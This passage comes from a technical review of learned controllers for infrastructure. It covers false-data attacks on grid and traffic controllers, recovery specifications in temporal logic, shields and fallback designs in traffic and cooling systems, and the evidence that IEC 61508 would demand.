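| Learned (A2C algorithm) | 6.4% | 8.9% |
| Learned (PPO algorithm) | 4.8% | 6.6% |

Shereen and colleagues think the learned controllers' more random output makes it harder to find a damaging attack, but the form of the controllers may be a simpler explanation. The conventional controller keeps shifting its reference until the reading matches the target, so a reading that stays 10% too low can leave the true voltage about 10% too high. The learned policies turn the latest readings directly into a reference, so a constant error does not keep adding to the correction. If so, a hand-written rule of the same form might resist attacks as well.

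The learned agents also observe only their own voltage and frequency, so the study provides little evidence about agents that depend on messages. Corrupting the readings of two generators did nearly as much harm as corrupting all four.

In the last row of the table, the average deviation stays within the usual 5% limit under the least harmful attack but exceeds it under the most harmful one. A tester who had tried only the least harmful attack would have passed the controller. What Shereen and colleagues call resilience is closer to robustness, because each run lasts 1.2 seconds and the study does not measure recovery after an attack.

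### A learned defence against load-altering attacks

In a load-altering attack, an attacker uses many hijacked high-wattage household devices, such as air conditioners, to unbalance supply and demand. Conventional protection disconnects fixed amounts of load or generation when the frequency crosses fixed thresholds, sometimes after a delay. Maiti and Dey (2024), in *Smart Grid Security*, trained a single reinforcement learning agent to disconnect load or generation earlier and in smaller amounts.

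In one simulation of a 39-bus grid with falsified power-flow readings, the frequency leaves its safe range of 59.5 to 60.5 Hz within a second. Conventional protection disconnects all generation after 2.5 seconds, but the frequency still passes 62 Hz, which may damage customers' equipment. The learned agent disconnects 15% of generation after 1.1 seconds, and the frequency returns to the safe range.

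Maiti and Dey describe the agent as formally verified. Their check works like those of the collision avoidance networks, splitting the input set into branches whenever a ReLU unit could be either on or off. The inputs include frequencies of up to 80 Hz. Maiti and Dey first treated all output frequencies outside 59.5 to 60.5 Hz, the range the agent's training rewards, as unsafe, and the check produced counterexamples. They then widened the safe range to 58 to 62 Hz, on the grounds that equipment damage begins only outside it. With the wider range, the check took 20 minutes and found no overlap between the outputs and the unsafe set.

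This does not prove that the grid's frequency stays between 58 and 62 Hz. The network's outputs are actions, such as how much load to disconnect, whereas the unsafe set consists of frequencies. Only a plant model can connect the two, and the algorithm does not contain one. The input set shows the problem too, because if the frequency has already reached 80 Hz, no action can have kept it below 62. At most, the check establishes a property of the network at a single step, and the paper does not explain how to read an output as a frequency. It also does not say whether the verified network was the one for the 14-bus, the 37-bus or the 39-bus grid. (As printed, the algorithm reports "safe" as soon as one branch passes, although a sound check must examine every branch. The toolbox they used may do so.)

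The evidence about the closed loop comes from tests in which the agent ran on a laptop and a real-time simulator modelled the three grids. The agent kept the frequency in the safe range, or returned it there, under each type of attack. Two earlier defences, each designed for one type of attack, failed against others. When the line data contained errors of up to 10%, the frequency deviation sometimes exceeded 0.5 Hz but never reached 2 Hz. Maiti and Dey trained the agent on one attack at a time and acknowledge that it may do worse against several at once.

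The agent protects the frequency partly by cutting off customers. In one test on the 14-bus grid, it disconnected 30% of the load in the first 0.6 seconds. The published runs last 5 to 30 seconds, and the results do not show when those customers would get their power back.

### Writing down recovery from a voltage dip

Even with a plant model, "the frequency always stays in range" is a poor specification of resilience, since an agent might satisfy it by disconnecting every customer. A better one sets how far service may drop, how soon it must return and how often it may fail.

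The last of these matters because repeated dips can do more harm than a single one. In 2024 a transmission-line fault in Virginia caused a series of voltage dips. Backup-power systems in data centres counted the dips and disconnected from the grid after several. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand at once, and most of it stayed offline for hours, according to Wang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers*.

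For a microgrid, let φ mean that the voltage at every inverter is between 95% and 105% of normal, and let D mean that none is below 70%. These limits and the times below are illustrative. A specification in signal temporal logic could then be

G[0, 3600] ( D and ( not φ → ( not φ U[0, 2] G[0, 60) φ ) ) )

where G means "always", U means "until", the arrow means "implies", and the brackets give times in seconds. In words, for the next hour no voltage may fall below 70%. Whenever any voltage leaves the normal band, all must be back within 2 seconds and then stay there for 60.

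D limits how deep a dip can be, and the 2 seconds limit how long it can last. The 60-second minimum spacing between dips limits them to 60 an hour. A 20-minute spacing would allow at most three an hour.

The part after the arrow is Chen and colleagues' resilience formula. They contrast it with a common stability formula, F[0, 2] G[0, 60) φ, where F means "eventually". Suppose the voltage recovers after 0.5 seconds, dips again at 0.8 seconds and recovers for good at 1.5 seconds. Equipment that counts dips would count two. The stability formula holds at the start of the first dip because the final recovery comes within the 2-second deadline. The resilience formula fails because it depends on the first recovery, which lasts only 0.3 seconds.

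The condition before the arrow is also necessary. Without it, the formula would require voltages to stay normal for 60 seconds after any moment when they are normal, which would rule out every later dip.

No controller can meet this specification if disturbances are unlimited. If a second short circuit follows 30 seconds after the first, the voltage dips again whatever the agents do. The specification must therefore include an assumption that limits disturbances, such as "at most one short circuit every two minutes, and at most one inverter or communication link lost".

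### A specification taken from a grid code

Wang and colleagues wrote such a specification for a draft rule of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. The rule requires a data centre to stay connected during voltage dips of limited depth and length and, during shallower dips, to keep drawing power in proportion to the voltage. Demand must return to 90% of its earlier level within two seconds after the voltage recovers. The rule does not specify how long demand must stay at that level, so Wang and colleagues added a holding time to prevent a momentary spike from counting as recovery.

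SolVRT searches for a controller that meets the specification in a linear model of the data centre, or proves that none exists. No such controller exists for a simulated 200-megawatt data centre with its original converters. With larger converters, SolVRT's controller rode through three simulated faults of different depths on a 140-bus grid.

They also tested a controller that minimizes a weighted sum of voltage deviation and control effort. Depending on the weight, the data centre rode through the fault, disconnected at once or disconnected 0.34 seconds later. A reinforcement learning reward is often a weighted sum too, so if a designer relies on the reward alone, the choice of weights can likewise determine whether the data centre stays connected.

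SolVRT's guarantee covers one workload and one voltage trace, the deepest and longest dip the rule allows. That trace is the worst case for staying connected, but the rule also requires the data centre to draw more power in shallow dips than in deep ones, so the rule might be harder to satisfy on a different trace. The controller is also not learned, and it manages a single site.

### The largest disturbance a system can take

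Other researchers fix the specification and look for the largest disturbance under which a system still meets it. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems* (2024) measures resilience by this limit.

For example, suppose a controller halves the voltage deviation at every step while a disturbance adds up to ε. The deviation starts at 10%, and the specification requires it to stay within 5% from step 2 onwards. After t steps, the deviation is at most

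0.10 × 0.5ᵗ + 2ε(1 − 0.5ᵗ).

At step 2 this equals 0.025 + 1.5ε, so ε can be at most about 1.7%. Later steps allow a larger ε. If the deadline were step 3, the limit would rise to about 2.1%, so allowing a slightly slower recovery would let the system meet the requirement under a disturbance more than a quarter larger.

*Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) designs controllers to make this limit as large as possible. For systems that change continuously, *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) computes a lower bound on the limit, so any error is on the safe side. *Energetic Resilience under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) instead measures how much extra energy a system needs to meet its specification despite a disturbance. An operator could use that figure to size a microgrid's batteries.

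### No recovery proof for a learned team

No published work appears to have verified a recovery specification of this kind for a learned multi-agent controller in infrastructure. Chen and colleagues apply their formula to a simulated flock, but they score individual trajectories and prove nothing about all possible ones. Hosseini and colleagues probably come closest. They check that an agent reaches a landmark and then stays there, but only for up to nine steps each way and not in a power system.

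Verification is difficult in large part because it has to cover so many steps. The agents in the four-generator microgrid act every 5 milliseconds, so a 2-second deadline spans 400 steps and a 60-second hold adds another 12,000. The forward analysis that Gates and colleagues applied to a power network covered three steps. An invariant could replace step-by-step analysis of the 60-second hold, but the tool would still have to show that the voltages reach the invariant set within 400 steps.

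This calculation is unnecessary for policies with stability built in, because their Lyapunov function limits how long the voltages take to settle. But that limit does not apply when agents act on false data.

### More AI-equipped operators, worse results

Any proof about a team also depends on assumptions about who is in it. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) simulates what happens when the mix of operators on a grid changes. It adapts an existing game in which generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which represent groups of customers, choose how much to consume. Every operator's payoff falls when supply and demand do not match.

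At each step, the model picks one operator at random to revise its choice, unless a simulated communication failure has cut that operator off. The operator chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(Tu), where u is the action's payoff and T is a constant, so better actions are more likely but a bad one is always possible. "AI-enabled" operators consider every possible action, while the others consider only actions close to their current one.

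Tapia and colleagues simulated mixes of between one and twelve AI-enabled operators of each type, running each mix 50 times for 1,000 steps. With one or three operators of each type, the total payoff rose to about −15,000, close to the maximum near 0, and stayed there. With more operators, the payoff rose faster, but in a growing number of runs it then fell towards a stable, much worse level of around −4.5 million.

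The falls begin when an operator makes a rare bad choice. An operator with a full range of actions can make a very large mistake, and the operators that act next may be unable to make a large enough correction. AI also has the advantages of deciding more often, losing contact less often, and picking the best action more reliably, but these did not cause such falls.

In the simulation, operators without AI cannot move far from their current choice. They do not interpret anything, although RAND, which published the study, writes in a plain-language account that they "struggled to make sense" of the others' moves.

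The study contains no trained policy, and it uses "AI" to mean only a wider choice of actions. A learned policy usually stops choosing actions at random once it is in operation, so its large mistakes would need another cause, such as an unfamiliar input. The model also leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published results of the original game, in which every operator considers every action. Their version of that game showed the same falls, so the result seems to depend more on the size of the operators' moves than on AI.

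A proof about one inverter's policy can still fail to apply if a neighbour changes its output by more than the proof assumed. In the earlier example of two inverters on one line, a change in one inverter's reactive power moves the other's voltage by 0.3 times as much. Suppose engineers verify the first inverter's policy on the assumption that its neighbour changes its output by at most 0.05 per step, which moves the voltage by at most 1.5%. If a new owner then installs a policy on the neighbour that can change its output by 0.4 per step, a single step can move the voltage by 12%, more than twice the permitted deviation. The proof no longer applies, even though the verified policy and the line are unchanged.

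The grid operator could require every inverter to limit its change per step, whatever policy it runs. The proof would then rely on this limit, which works like the promises between production units, rather than on the neighbour's policy. But when Tapia and colleagues restricted the AI-enabled operators to nearby actions as well, the runs stabilised at about −970,000, far below what the best mixes achieved. In a real microgrid, a tight limit could also slow the inverters' response to a fault, when they may need to make large changes quickly.

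## Traffic signals and cooling plants: learned control inside conventional limits

Traffic engineers have long imposed fixed limits on signal controllers, whatever program the controllers run. Google has put similar limits on learned controllers for cooling plants. An engineer can check these limits without analysing a neural network, so operators can use a policy that nobody has verified. But the limits do not ensure that the policy performs well, and they depend on a conventional controller that can take over in time.

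### What a learned signal policy may choose

Engineers group traffic movements that can safely go together into phases. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of obstacles to deployment, cites a count in which 62% of studies let the policy choose the next phase and its length. Another 32% let it adjust a repeating cycle, as in Taoyuan.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) uses the eight-phase layout of real signal controllers. The phases form two groups of four, called rings, and the policy picks one phase from each ring. Only eight of the sixteen pairs are compatible, and not all eight are available at every moment. A phase must complete its minimum green and its clearance interval before another can replace it, and both rings must switch between the main street and the cross street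 together.

The software enforces these rules by masking. The network gives each pair a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If three pairs score 2, 1 and 0.5, their probabilities are 63%, 23% and 14%. If the first pair is not allowed, the software replaces its score with a very large negative number. Its probability falls to zero, so the policy cannot choose it, whatever score the network gave it. The other two probabilities rise to 62% and 38%.

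A minimum green helps prevent the rear-end crashes that can happen when a light changes sooner than drivers expect. The US Federal Highway Administration's archived *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* gives typical minimums of 10 to 15 seconds for through traffic on fast major roads and 2 to 5 seconds for left turns. The clearance interval, a yellow light followed by red in all directions, empties the intersection before conflicting traffic moves. A maximum green limits how long other traffic waits, even if a broken detector keeps registering cars that are not there.

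### The conflict monitor

These rules run in software, which can have faults, so a separate device called a conflict monitor checks the electrical signals that reach the lamps. If two crossing streams both get a green, the monitor takes control of the lamps from the signal controller and makes them flash. It is an interlock, like the automatic shutdown devices in an industrial plant.

The Texas transport department's (TxDOT) *Traffic Signals Manual* specifies flashing red in every direction after a malfunction, so that all drivers stop before they cross. California's transport department (Caltrans, 2026) requires scheduled changes to flashing to wait for a suitable point in the cycle, but the conflict monitor may start flashing at any time.

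The monitor works the same way after engineers retrain the policy, and false vehicle counts do not affect it. It responds only to faults at its own intersection, though, and several hazards remain:

| Hazard | Protection | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing streams both get a green | Compatible pairs, conflict monitor | Drivers ignore a red light |
| Cars are still crossing when the signal changes | Clearance interval | Cars are stuck because the road ahead is full |
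| One movement waits too long | Maximum green for the others | The policy keeps choosing other phases |
| False vehicle counts | Minimum and maximum green | Green time goes to empty lanes |
| A queue blocks the previous intersection | None | Congestion spreads across the network |

The last hazard can arise even if every signal operates within the rules, as in the earlier example of two signals that together overfill the road between them. In that example, every green is long enough and none conflict, so the conflict monitor does not trip.

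### The project with Econolite

In *Alleviating Traffic Congestion*, Fang and Sadeh report on a US transport department project to bring multi-agent learning closer to use on real streets. They partnered with Econolite, whose products they say control over two-thirds of US intersections. The project received $200,000, according to the US Transportation Research Board (TRB).

The team built a simulation of 36 intersections in Strongsville, Ohio, and matched it to minute-by-minute vehicle counts for each lane. They compared the town's existing timings with a learned multi-agent policy and a simple greedy rule for picking phases. Fang and Sadeh write that the learned policy brought "meaningful improvements" over the existing timings, but they give no figures and don't say whether it beat the greedy rule. That comparison matters because a simple queue-based rule came within three seconds of the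 best learned policy in off-peak Taoyuan.

They did not test the policy on the street. Their review of the obstacles explains some of the reasons:

- Loop detectors wear out, and cameras lose accuracy at night and in bad weather. In one count, 67% of papers did not specify where the policy's data would come from.
- Agencies report that poor radio signals delay or lose messages between intersections, which few learning studies take into account.
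- Agencies need to audit a policy's decisions, which is hard with a neural network. The project has begun work on policies in the form of decision trees.
- Of 160 papers in the same count, only one modelled pedestrians.

The choice of simulator is another source of doubt. Fang and Sadeh ran the same traffic through SUMO, a detailed simulator, and CityFlow, a faster one built for reinforcement learning, and found that the two are not statistically equivalent. Their test was too easy to fail, because it checked whether the average error between the simulators was zero, and any difference makes that average larger than zero. The size of the error is more informative. For travel time, it was about twice as large on a congested network as on an uncongested one, so the simulators differ most in the conditions where better signal control is most needed.

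### Unfamiliar traffic

Kwesiga and colleagues tested how a policy performs under traffic demand that was absent from its training. They simulated a single four-way intersection without right turns, and trained one policy only on traffic pattern A and another on patterns A, B and C. They compared both with actuated control, the usual method in practice, in which detectors extend or end each green. They re-optimized the actuated timings for every test pattern, which makes this a strong baseline.

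The table gives the distance between patterns on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1:

| Test pattern | Distance from A | Distance from nearest of A, B, C | Trained on A only | Trained on A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 11–30% less delay | 11–32% less delay |
| E | 0.216 | 0.205 | Less delay on most movements | Less delay on most movements |
| D | 0.603 | 0.349 | More delay on two eastbound movements | Less delay on most movements |

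Kwesiga and colleagues conclude that varied training makes the policy robust. That seems right, but the second policy also had an easier test, since pattern D is much closer to B than to A. A fairer comparison would use a pattern equally far from every pattern either policy was trained on. Even the second policy caused slightly longer delays on pattern D for two left turns, each with only 60 cars an hour. The reward counts total delay, so the policy can increase its reward by making a few drivers wait longer if that reduces the total.

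They also restricted demand to between 50% and 105% of the intersection's capacity. Above 105%, both kinds of control keep reaching their maximum green times and behave much like a fixed timetable. The restriction is reasonable for comparing controllers, but it excludes the severe congestion in which queues spread from one intersection to the next. An earlier design by Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2025) trains several agents with a shared critic to coordinate a whole corridor, but the 2026 robustness tests cover one intersection with perfect sensors.

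### False vehicle counts

Stern and Kiani (2026), in *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, tested how learned signal control performs when vehicle counts are false. (CAVs are connected and automated vehicles, which can report their own arrival to a signal.) The researchers simulated four intersections in Hennepin County, Minnesota, each with its own learned policy. At each intersection, the attack added imaginary vehicles to the counts for one randomly chosen phase. The average number added ranged from about one to five, and the researchers ran ten 45-minute simulations at each level.

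Without an attack, the learned signals left fewer cars waiting than a fixed timetable. The learned signals performed worse as the attacks grew, while the timetable performed the same because it does not use vehicle counts. At peak hours, queues grew under every controller, even without an attack. The results appear only as graphs, so it is hard to state precisely how much worse the learned signals became.

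The policies may also be unusually fragile because they trained for only ten episodes of 200 steps, or about 100 minutes of simulated traffic if the simulator's time unit is one second. Kwesiga and colleagues used 5,000 one-hour episodes. On the other hand, the attack was random, and an attacker who searched for the most damaging counts would probably do more harm.

Stern and Kiani propose that each agent should learn from its own reward and those of its immediate neighbours, rather than from the whole network's. This reduced the number of stopped cars, but they report the reduction only for a noise level of 0.11, far below the attack levels of 1 to 5. The experiment therefore shows better learning under slight noise, but not whether the method defends against the attacks. Switching to the timetable would be a simpler defence, if somebody detects the false counts.

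### A shield that balances queues

The limits described so far prevent collisions but not congestion. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues at Graz University of Technology (TU Graz) developed a shield that deals with queues (*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, 2020). It overrides a signal's command when the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks of interfering, whereas the shields in the platoon and the plant block actions that could be unsafe.

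Let n, s, e and w be the numbers of cars waiting on the four approaches. The shield minimizes the long-run average of

½ |max(n, s) − max(e, w)| + ½ c,

where c is a fixed charge for each override and zero otherwise. With 3 cars waiting to the north, 2 to the south, 9 to the east and 4 to the west, the first term is 3. An override with c = 5 adds 2.5, so it pays off if it soon evens out the queues.

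To keep the calculation small, the shield treats all queues above a cut-off as equal. The cut-off starts at 3, so the shield at first treats queues of 3 and 9 as balanced and is unlikely to intervene. Every 500 seconds it raises the cut-offs to match the queues it has observed, updates its estimates of how traffic moves, and computes a new strategy. With a cut-off of 9 this takes 0.16 seconds, compared with 632 seconds for an earlier method. The earlier method was slower because it assumed the signal controller might do the worst possible thing at any time. The new method assumes the controller will keep behaving roughly as it has so far, so it loses the worst-case guarantee.

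Pranger and colleagues tested six shielded junctions in a simulation of Helsinki. They blocked part of a highway for 5,000 seconds, which sent its traffic onto smaller roads. Congestion built up when the junctions had no shields, and adding shields cut total waiting time by "orders of magnitude".

The baseline was weak, however. In the thesis behind these experiments, *Benchmarking for Adaptive Shielding*, Deixelberger (2021) explains that software generated the signals' fixed timings from map data, with about 45 seconds per phase. Almost any controller that responds to queues should beat such timings after a major diversion. Pranger and colleagues did not include a learned controller in the published experiments and left that to future work. Each shield also balances only its own junction, so it cannot guarantee that a queue will not reach the next junction.

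The thesis also describes a problem with how the shield counted cars. The imported map divided streets into short sections, and the shield counted cars only in the last one, so it registered at most two waiting cars even when the queue filled the street. Deixelberger corrected this by joining the sections together. A real detector that covers only the last few metres of a lane would undercount long queues in the same way.

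### Learned control on real roads

In 2022, Chen, Fang and Sadeh knew of no learned signal controller in use. In March 2026, Kwesiga and colleagues still listed problems to solve before field deployment, so learned controllers do not seem to be in regular use on public roads yet.

Torabi, Zalila-Wenkstern and colleagues installed agents at three major intersections in Richardson, Texas (*Deployment of a Plug-In Multi-Agent System for Traffic Signal Timing*). The agents exchange messages and adjust their timings together. This does not require learning, and the summary of the system does not mention trained policies.

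*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes the clearest field case of multi-agent infrastructure control, in which 67 learned controllers set speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The engineers trained the policies in a simulator and installed them on the road without retraining. Masking and several safety guards keep the posted limits within the rules of the state transport department and the traffic management centre. However, drivers may ignore a speed limit, and a badly chosen one is less immediately dangerous than a badly timed green light.

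### Cooling at Google and in commercial buildings

Field evidence for cooling dates back to 2016, when Google began using a learned system that recommended settings to data-centre operators. Evans and Gao (2016) reported in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that the system cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%.

Two years later, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, described a version that applies its own settings. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks the best combination that meets its constraints. It is a single controller rather than a team of agents. Its safeguards include:

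- **Action limits.** The system checks every action against constraints that the operators set.
- **An uncertainty threshold.** It discards actions if it has too little confidence in their predicted effects.
- **A second check.** The data centre's own control system tests each instruction against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.
- **Automatic fallback.** If the learned controller violates a constraint, control passes smoothly to a neutral state, and conventional rules are available as a backup.
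- **Human override.** Operators can leave the learned mode at any time.

Savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Google kept the system within a narrower operating range than it might have, accepting smaller savings in return for safety.

Google researchers also tested learned control of the air on a server floor. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues let a controller learn from a few hours of experiments on the real equipment. They limited the range of each setting and how far it could change in one step. The controller kept conditions safe and was more efficient than the existing one.

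Luo, Paduraru and colleagues then ran live trials at two commercial sites with Trane, a maker of building controls (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Energy use fell by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The savings from these projects are hard to compare because the buildings and their original controls differ, and the companies involved reported all the figures. The results are still good evidence that a controller can save energy within strict limits. To judge the fallback, an operator would also need a record of how often it took over and what happened next.

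### The moment of handover

The cooling system and a signal with a backup timetable share a design. A learned controller runs the equipment within set limits, and a simple, trusted controller takes over if the learned one goes outside them. Control engineers call this a simplex architecture. It protects the equipment only if the trusted controller can still return the system to safe operation from the state it is in at the takeover.

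Suppose a server room must stay below 32 °C and warms by 1 °C a minute when cooling stops. A monitor checks the temperature once a minute, and the backup chiller takes four minutes to start. If the handover threshold is 30 °C, the room may reach almost 31 °C before the monitor reacts and almost 35 °C before the chiller starts. To stay within the limit, the threshold H must satisfy

H + r(d + s) ≤ 32,

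where r is the rate of warming, d the longest delay before the monitor reacts and s the start-up time. Here H can be at most 32 − 1 × (1 + 4) = 27 °C. If the chiller idles on standby and can start in one minute, H can be 30 °C, but idling uses some of the energy that the learned controller was meant to save.

An early handover is not enough if the backup is too weak. Suppose one cooling unit has failed and the rest can remove only 90% of the heat. The room then keeps warming by 0.1 °C a minute even after the backup takes over. Lowering the handover threshold by one degree gains ten minutes, but the room still overheats unless somebody repairs the unit or shuts down some servers.

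A test of the backup can miss both problems. If the conventional controller has been running all day, the chillers are already on when the test begins. A learned controller may have switched them off to save energy, so the backup would start from a worse state than any it reaches when running alone. The operator therefore has to show that the backup can recover from every state the learned controller's limits allow. Showing this requires the same kind of calculation as finding a shield's winning region, and it needs a plant model.

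Switching traffic signals to flashing red can stop conflicting greens at almost any moment, but it does not clear a queue. Even a working timetable may take a long time to clear one. Suppose the timetable serves 20 cars per 90-second cycle while 18 arrive. If 20 cars are waiting when it takes over, the queue clears in 15 minutes, but 60 cars take 45 minutes. If a full road ahead lets only 17 cars leave per cycle, the queue keeps growing.

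When one intersection in a multi-agent system switches from its learned policy to a timetable, conditions also change at the others. The neighbouring policies learned to work with a signal that responded to traffic, not one that follows a timetable. Neither Kwesiga and colleagues nor Stern and Kiani tested this mixture. An engineer could test it in simulation by switching signals to their timetables one at a time, starting from the queues that the learned policies leave.

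## Functional safety standards: the evidence a learned controller would need

The fixed limits on traffic signals and cooling plants resemble what industrial engineers call safety functions. IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard, sets out how to design safety functions for electrical, electronic and programmable equipment in any industry, and what evidence should support them. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) explains that the standard is not harmonised under any EU directive, but that developers use it widely and often have an outside body, such as a TÜV organisation, assess their components.

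### From a hazard to an integrity level

The work starts with a hazard analysis, in which analysts list the events that could injure people or damage property or the environment, and decide how rare each must be. For example, if the 50-litre store in one of the simulated plant's production units held a corrosive liquid, an overflow could burn a worker. The analysts might tolerate at most 10⁻⁷ overflows per hour, or about one in 1,100 years.

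A safety function is an action that keeps the equipment in a safe state, or returns it to one, when a particular event threatens. Here it could be "when the volume reaches 40 litres, close all three inlets within one second". Together the inlets deliver at most 9.45 litres per second, so the volume stops at 49.45 litres or less.

This function can fail in two ways. In a random failure, a part such as a valve wears out at an unpredictable time, and engineers can estimate the rate from records of similar parts. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design or software, and recurs whenever the same conditions do. If a programmer types 49 litres instead of 40, every copy of the program has the fault, so a spare computer running it doesn't help. Errors in a trained network are also systematic, because every copy has the same weights.

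IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour for a function needed continuously or more than once a year. For a function needed less often, it limits the probability that the function fails when needed.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% to 1% |
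| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 0.001% to 0.01% |

Engineers calculate these figures for random hardware failures. For systematic failures, the standard instead lists techniques for design, testing and review, and recommends more demanding ones at higher levels. Neither approach fits a neural network well. A network has no failure record like a valve's, and most of the techniques assume that a person wrote the code to a specification.

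### The 2010 edition and its successor

The current edition dates from 2010. Its software tables have one row on artificial intelligence, which covers programs that predict or correct faults. The standard makes no recommendation for or against them at SIL 1 and recommends against them at SILs 2 to 4. It gives the same advice about software that reconfigures itself during operation. Developers may depart from this advice if they justify doing so. The tables do not cover learned controllers.

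ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, was the first step towards filling this gap. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report describes both of those rows as under review and notes that some safety standards forbid AI outright.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) is Part 1 of the third edition of IEC 61508. Voting on it closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

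The new edition sorts software into three classes, taken from TR 5469. BSI, the British standards body, published a draft scope under the same title. According to that draft, IEC 61508 will apply to class I on its own and to class II only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it will cover only the hardware that runs the software. The draft also requires developers to consider malicious acts in the hazard analysis, but refers them to other standards for the defences.

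### Classes of technology and levels of use

In TR 5469, a technology belongs to class I if developers can build and review it under existing safety standards. It belongs to class II if it needs additional methods and those methods can be identified. It belongs to class III if no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. Parts of one controller can fall into different classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

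The report also allows a learned model in class I if people can analyse and verify its parameters after training. Of the controllers covered so far, the local voltage rule of Yuan and colleagues probably comes closest to meeting this condition, because each inverter's network is a decreasing function of one input, which an engineer can plot and check. A switching policy for a 118-substation grid seems to belong in class III.

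The second scale describes how the AI is used. The examples here are illustrative:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions for the safety-related system | A policy that disconnects load to protect the frequency |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but makes no decisions for it | A program that flags suspicious sensor readings |
| B1 | Used only in development, to produce a function that can decide automatically | A program that learns a shutdown rule, which engineers then fix in code |
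| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A program that writes tests |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A tank controller whose mistakes trigger the shutdown |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A purchasing policy on a separate computer |

Class III technology is acceptable only at level D. Learning during operation is also allowed only at level D, which conflicts with the fully decentralized learning that Ding and Pournaras recommend, unless the learning agents have no influence on safety.

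TR 5469 gives no figures linking types of AI to integrity levels, a gap that the certification company Nemko also points out. It is a technical report, so its guidance is not binding on developers.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn ISO/IEC TR 5469 into a specification with requirements. The series has three parts, for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC say it covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to "design, develop and verify" safety functions. TR 5469 mentions only design and development, so verification is new.

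Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, entered the work programme in May 2024. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. None of the three parts appears to have been published yet. If the new IEC 61508 comes out first, its rule for class II will depend on a document that developers can't yet buy.

### 3,400 years without a failure

Suppose a company wants to show from operating experience alone that its learned controller fails dangerously less than once in 10⁷ hours, the upper limit for SIL 3. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 0.05, so

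T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/10⁻⁷ = 3 × 10⁷ hours,

or about 3,400 years. (This is the 3/n rule from the grid simulations, with hours instead of runs.) A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 5,400 years. The same calculation gives 34 years for the upper limit of SIL 1 and 34,000 for SIL 4.

A thousand installations could accumulate the hours in 3.4 years, but all of them would have to run the same weights under conditions that vary independently. Thirteen inverters on one feeder don't count as thirteen installations, because one cloud can affect them all. If the company retrains the policy every year, the count restarts each time and never reaches the required hours. A year of failure-free operation at 1,000 sites supports a failure rate of only 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

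In simulation, a hundred computers that each run 1,000 times faster than real time would need 300 hours, or less than two weeks. But the company would then have to show that dangerous situations missing from the simulator arise less than once in 10⁷ hours, which is the same problem as before.

IEC 61508 accepts operating history as "proven in use" evidence for some existing components. IEC has revised the annex on this for the third edition, adding explanations and examples.

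### How a proof changes the burden

A proof covers every case in its model at once, so nobody has to wait for the rare ones to occur. If a shield provably prevents overflow in the plant model, the real store can overflow only if something outside the proof goes wrong. The overflow rate is then at most

r(model) + r(sensors) + r(hardware),

where the terms are the rates at which the plant leaves the model's limits, the sensors mislead the shield, and the computer or valves fail. The policy's own error rate does not appear, so the 3,400 years of operation are unnecessary for this property.

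The remaining terms can still be large. The proof assumes that each inlet delivers at most 3.15 litres per second. If a pressure surge breaks that limit once in ten years, r(model) is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 100 times the target. Not every surge would cause an overflow, but someone would have to show how few would. It would be better to fit each inlet with a metal plate whose hole is too small to let more through. Engineers would then have to assess the plate, which they know how to do, instead of the neural network's response to surges.

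Similarly, if the level sensor sticks at 30 litres, even a perfect shield keeps the inlets open. The sum doesn't include errors in the specification, because they have no meaningful hourly rate. If maintenance staff fit a lining that reduces the store's capacity to 48 litres, the proof for a 50-litre store remains valid, but the liquid spills.

### Requirements that learned teams find hard to meet

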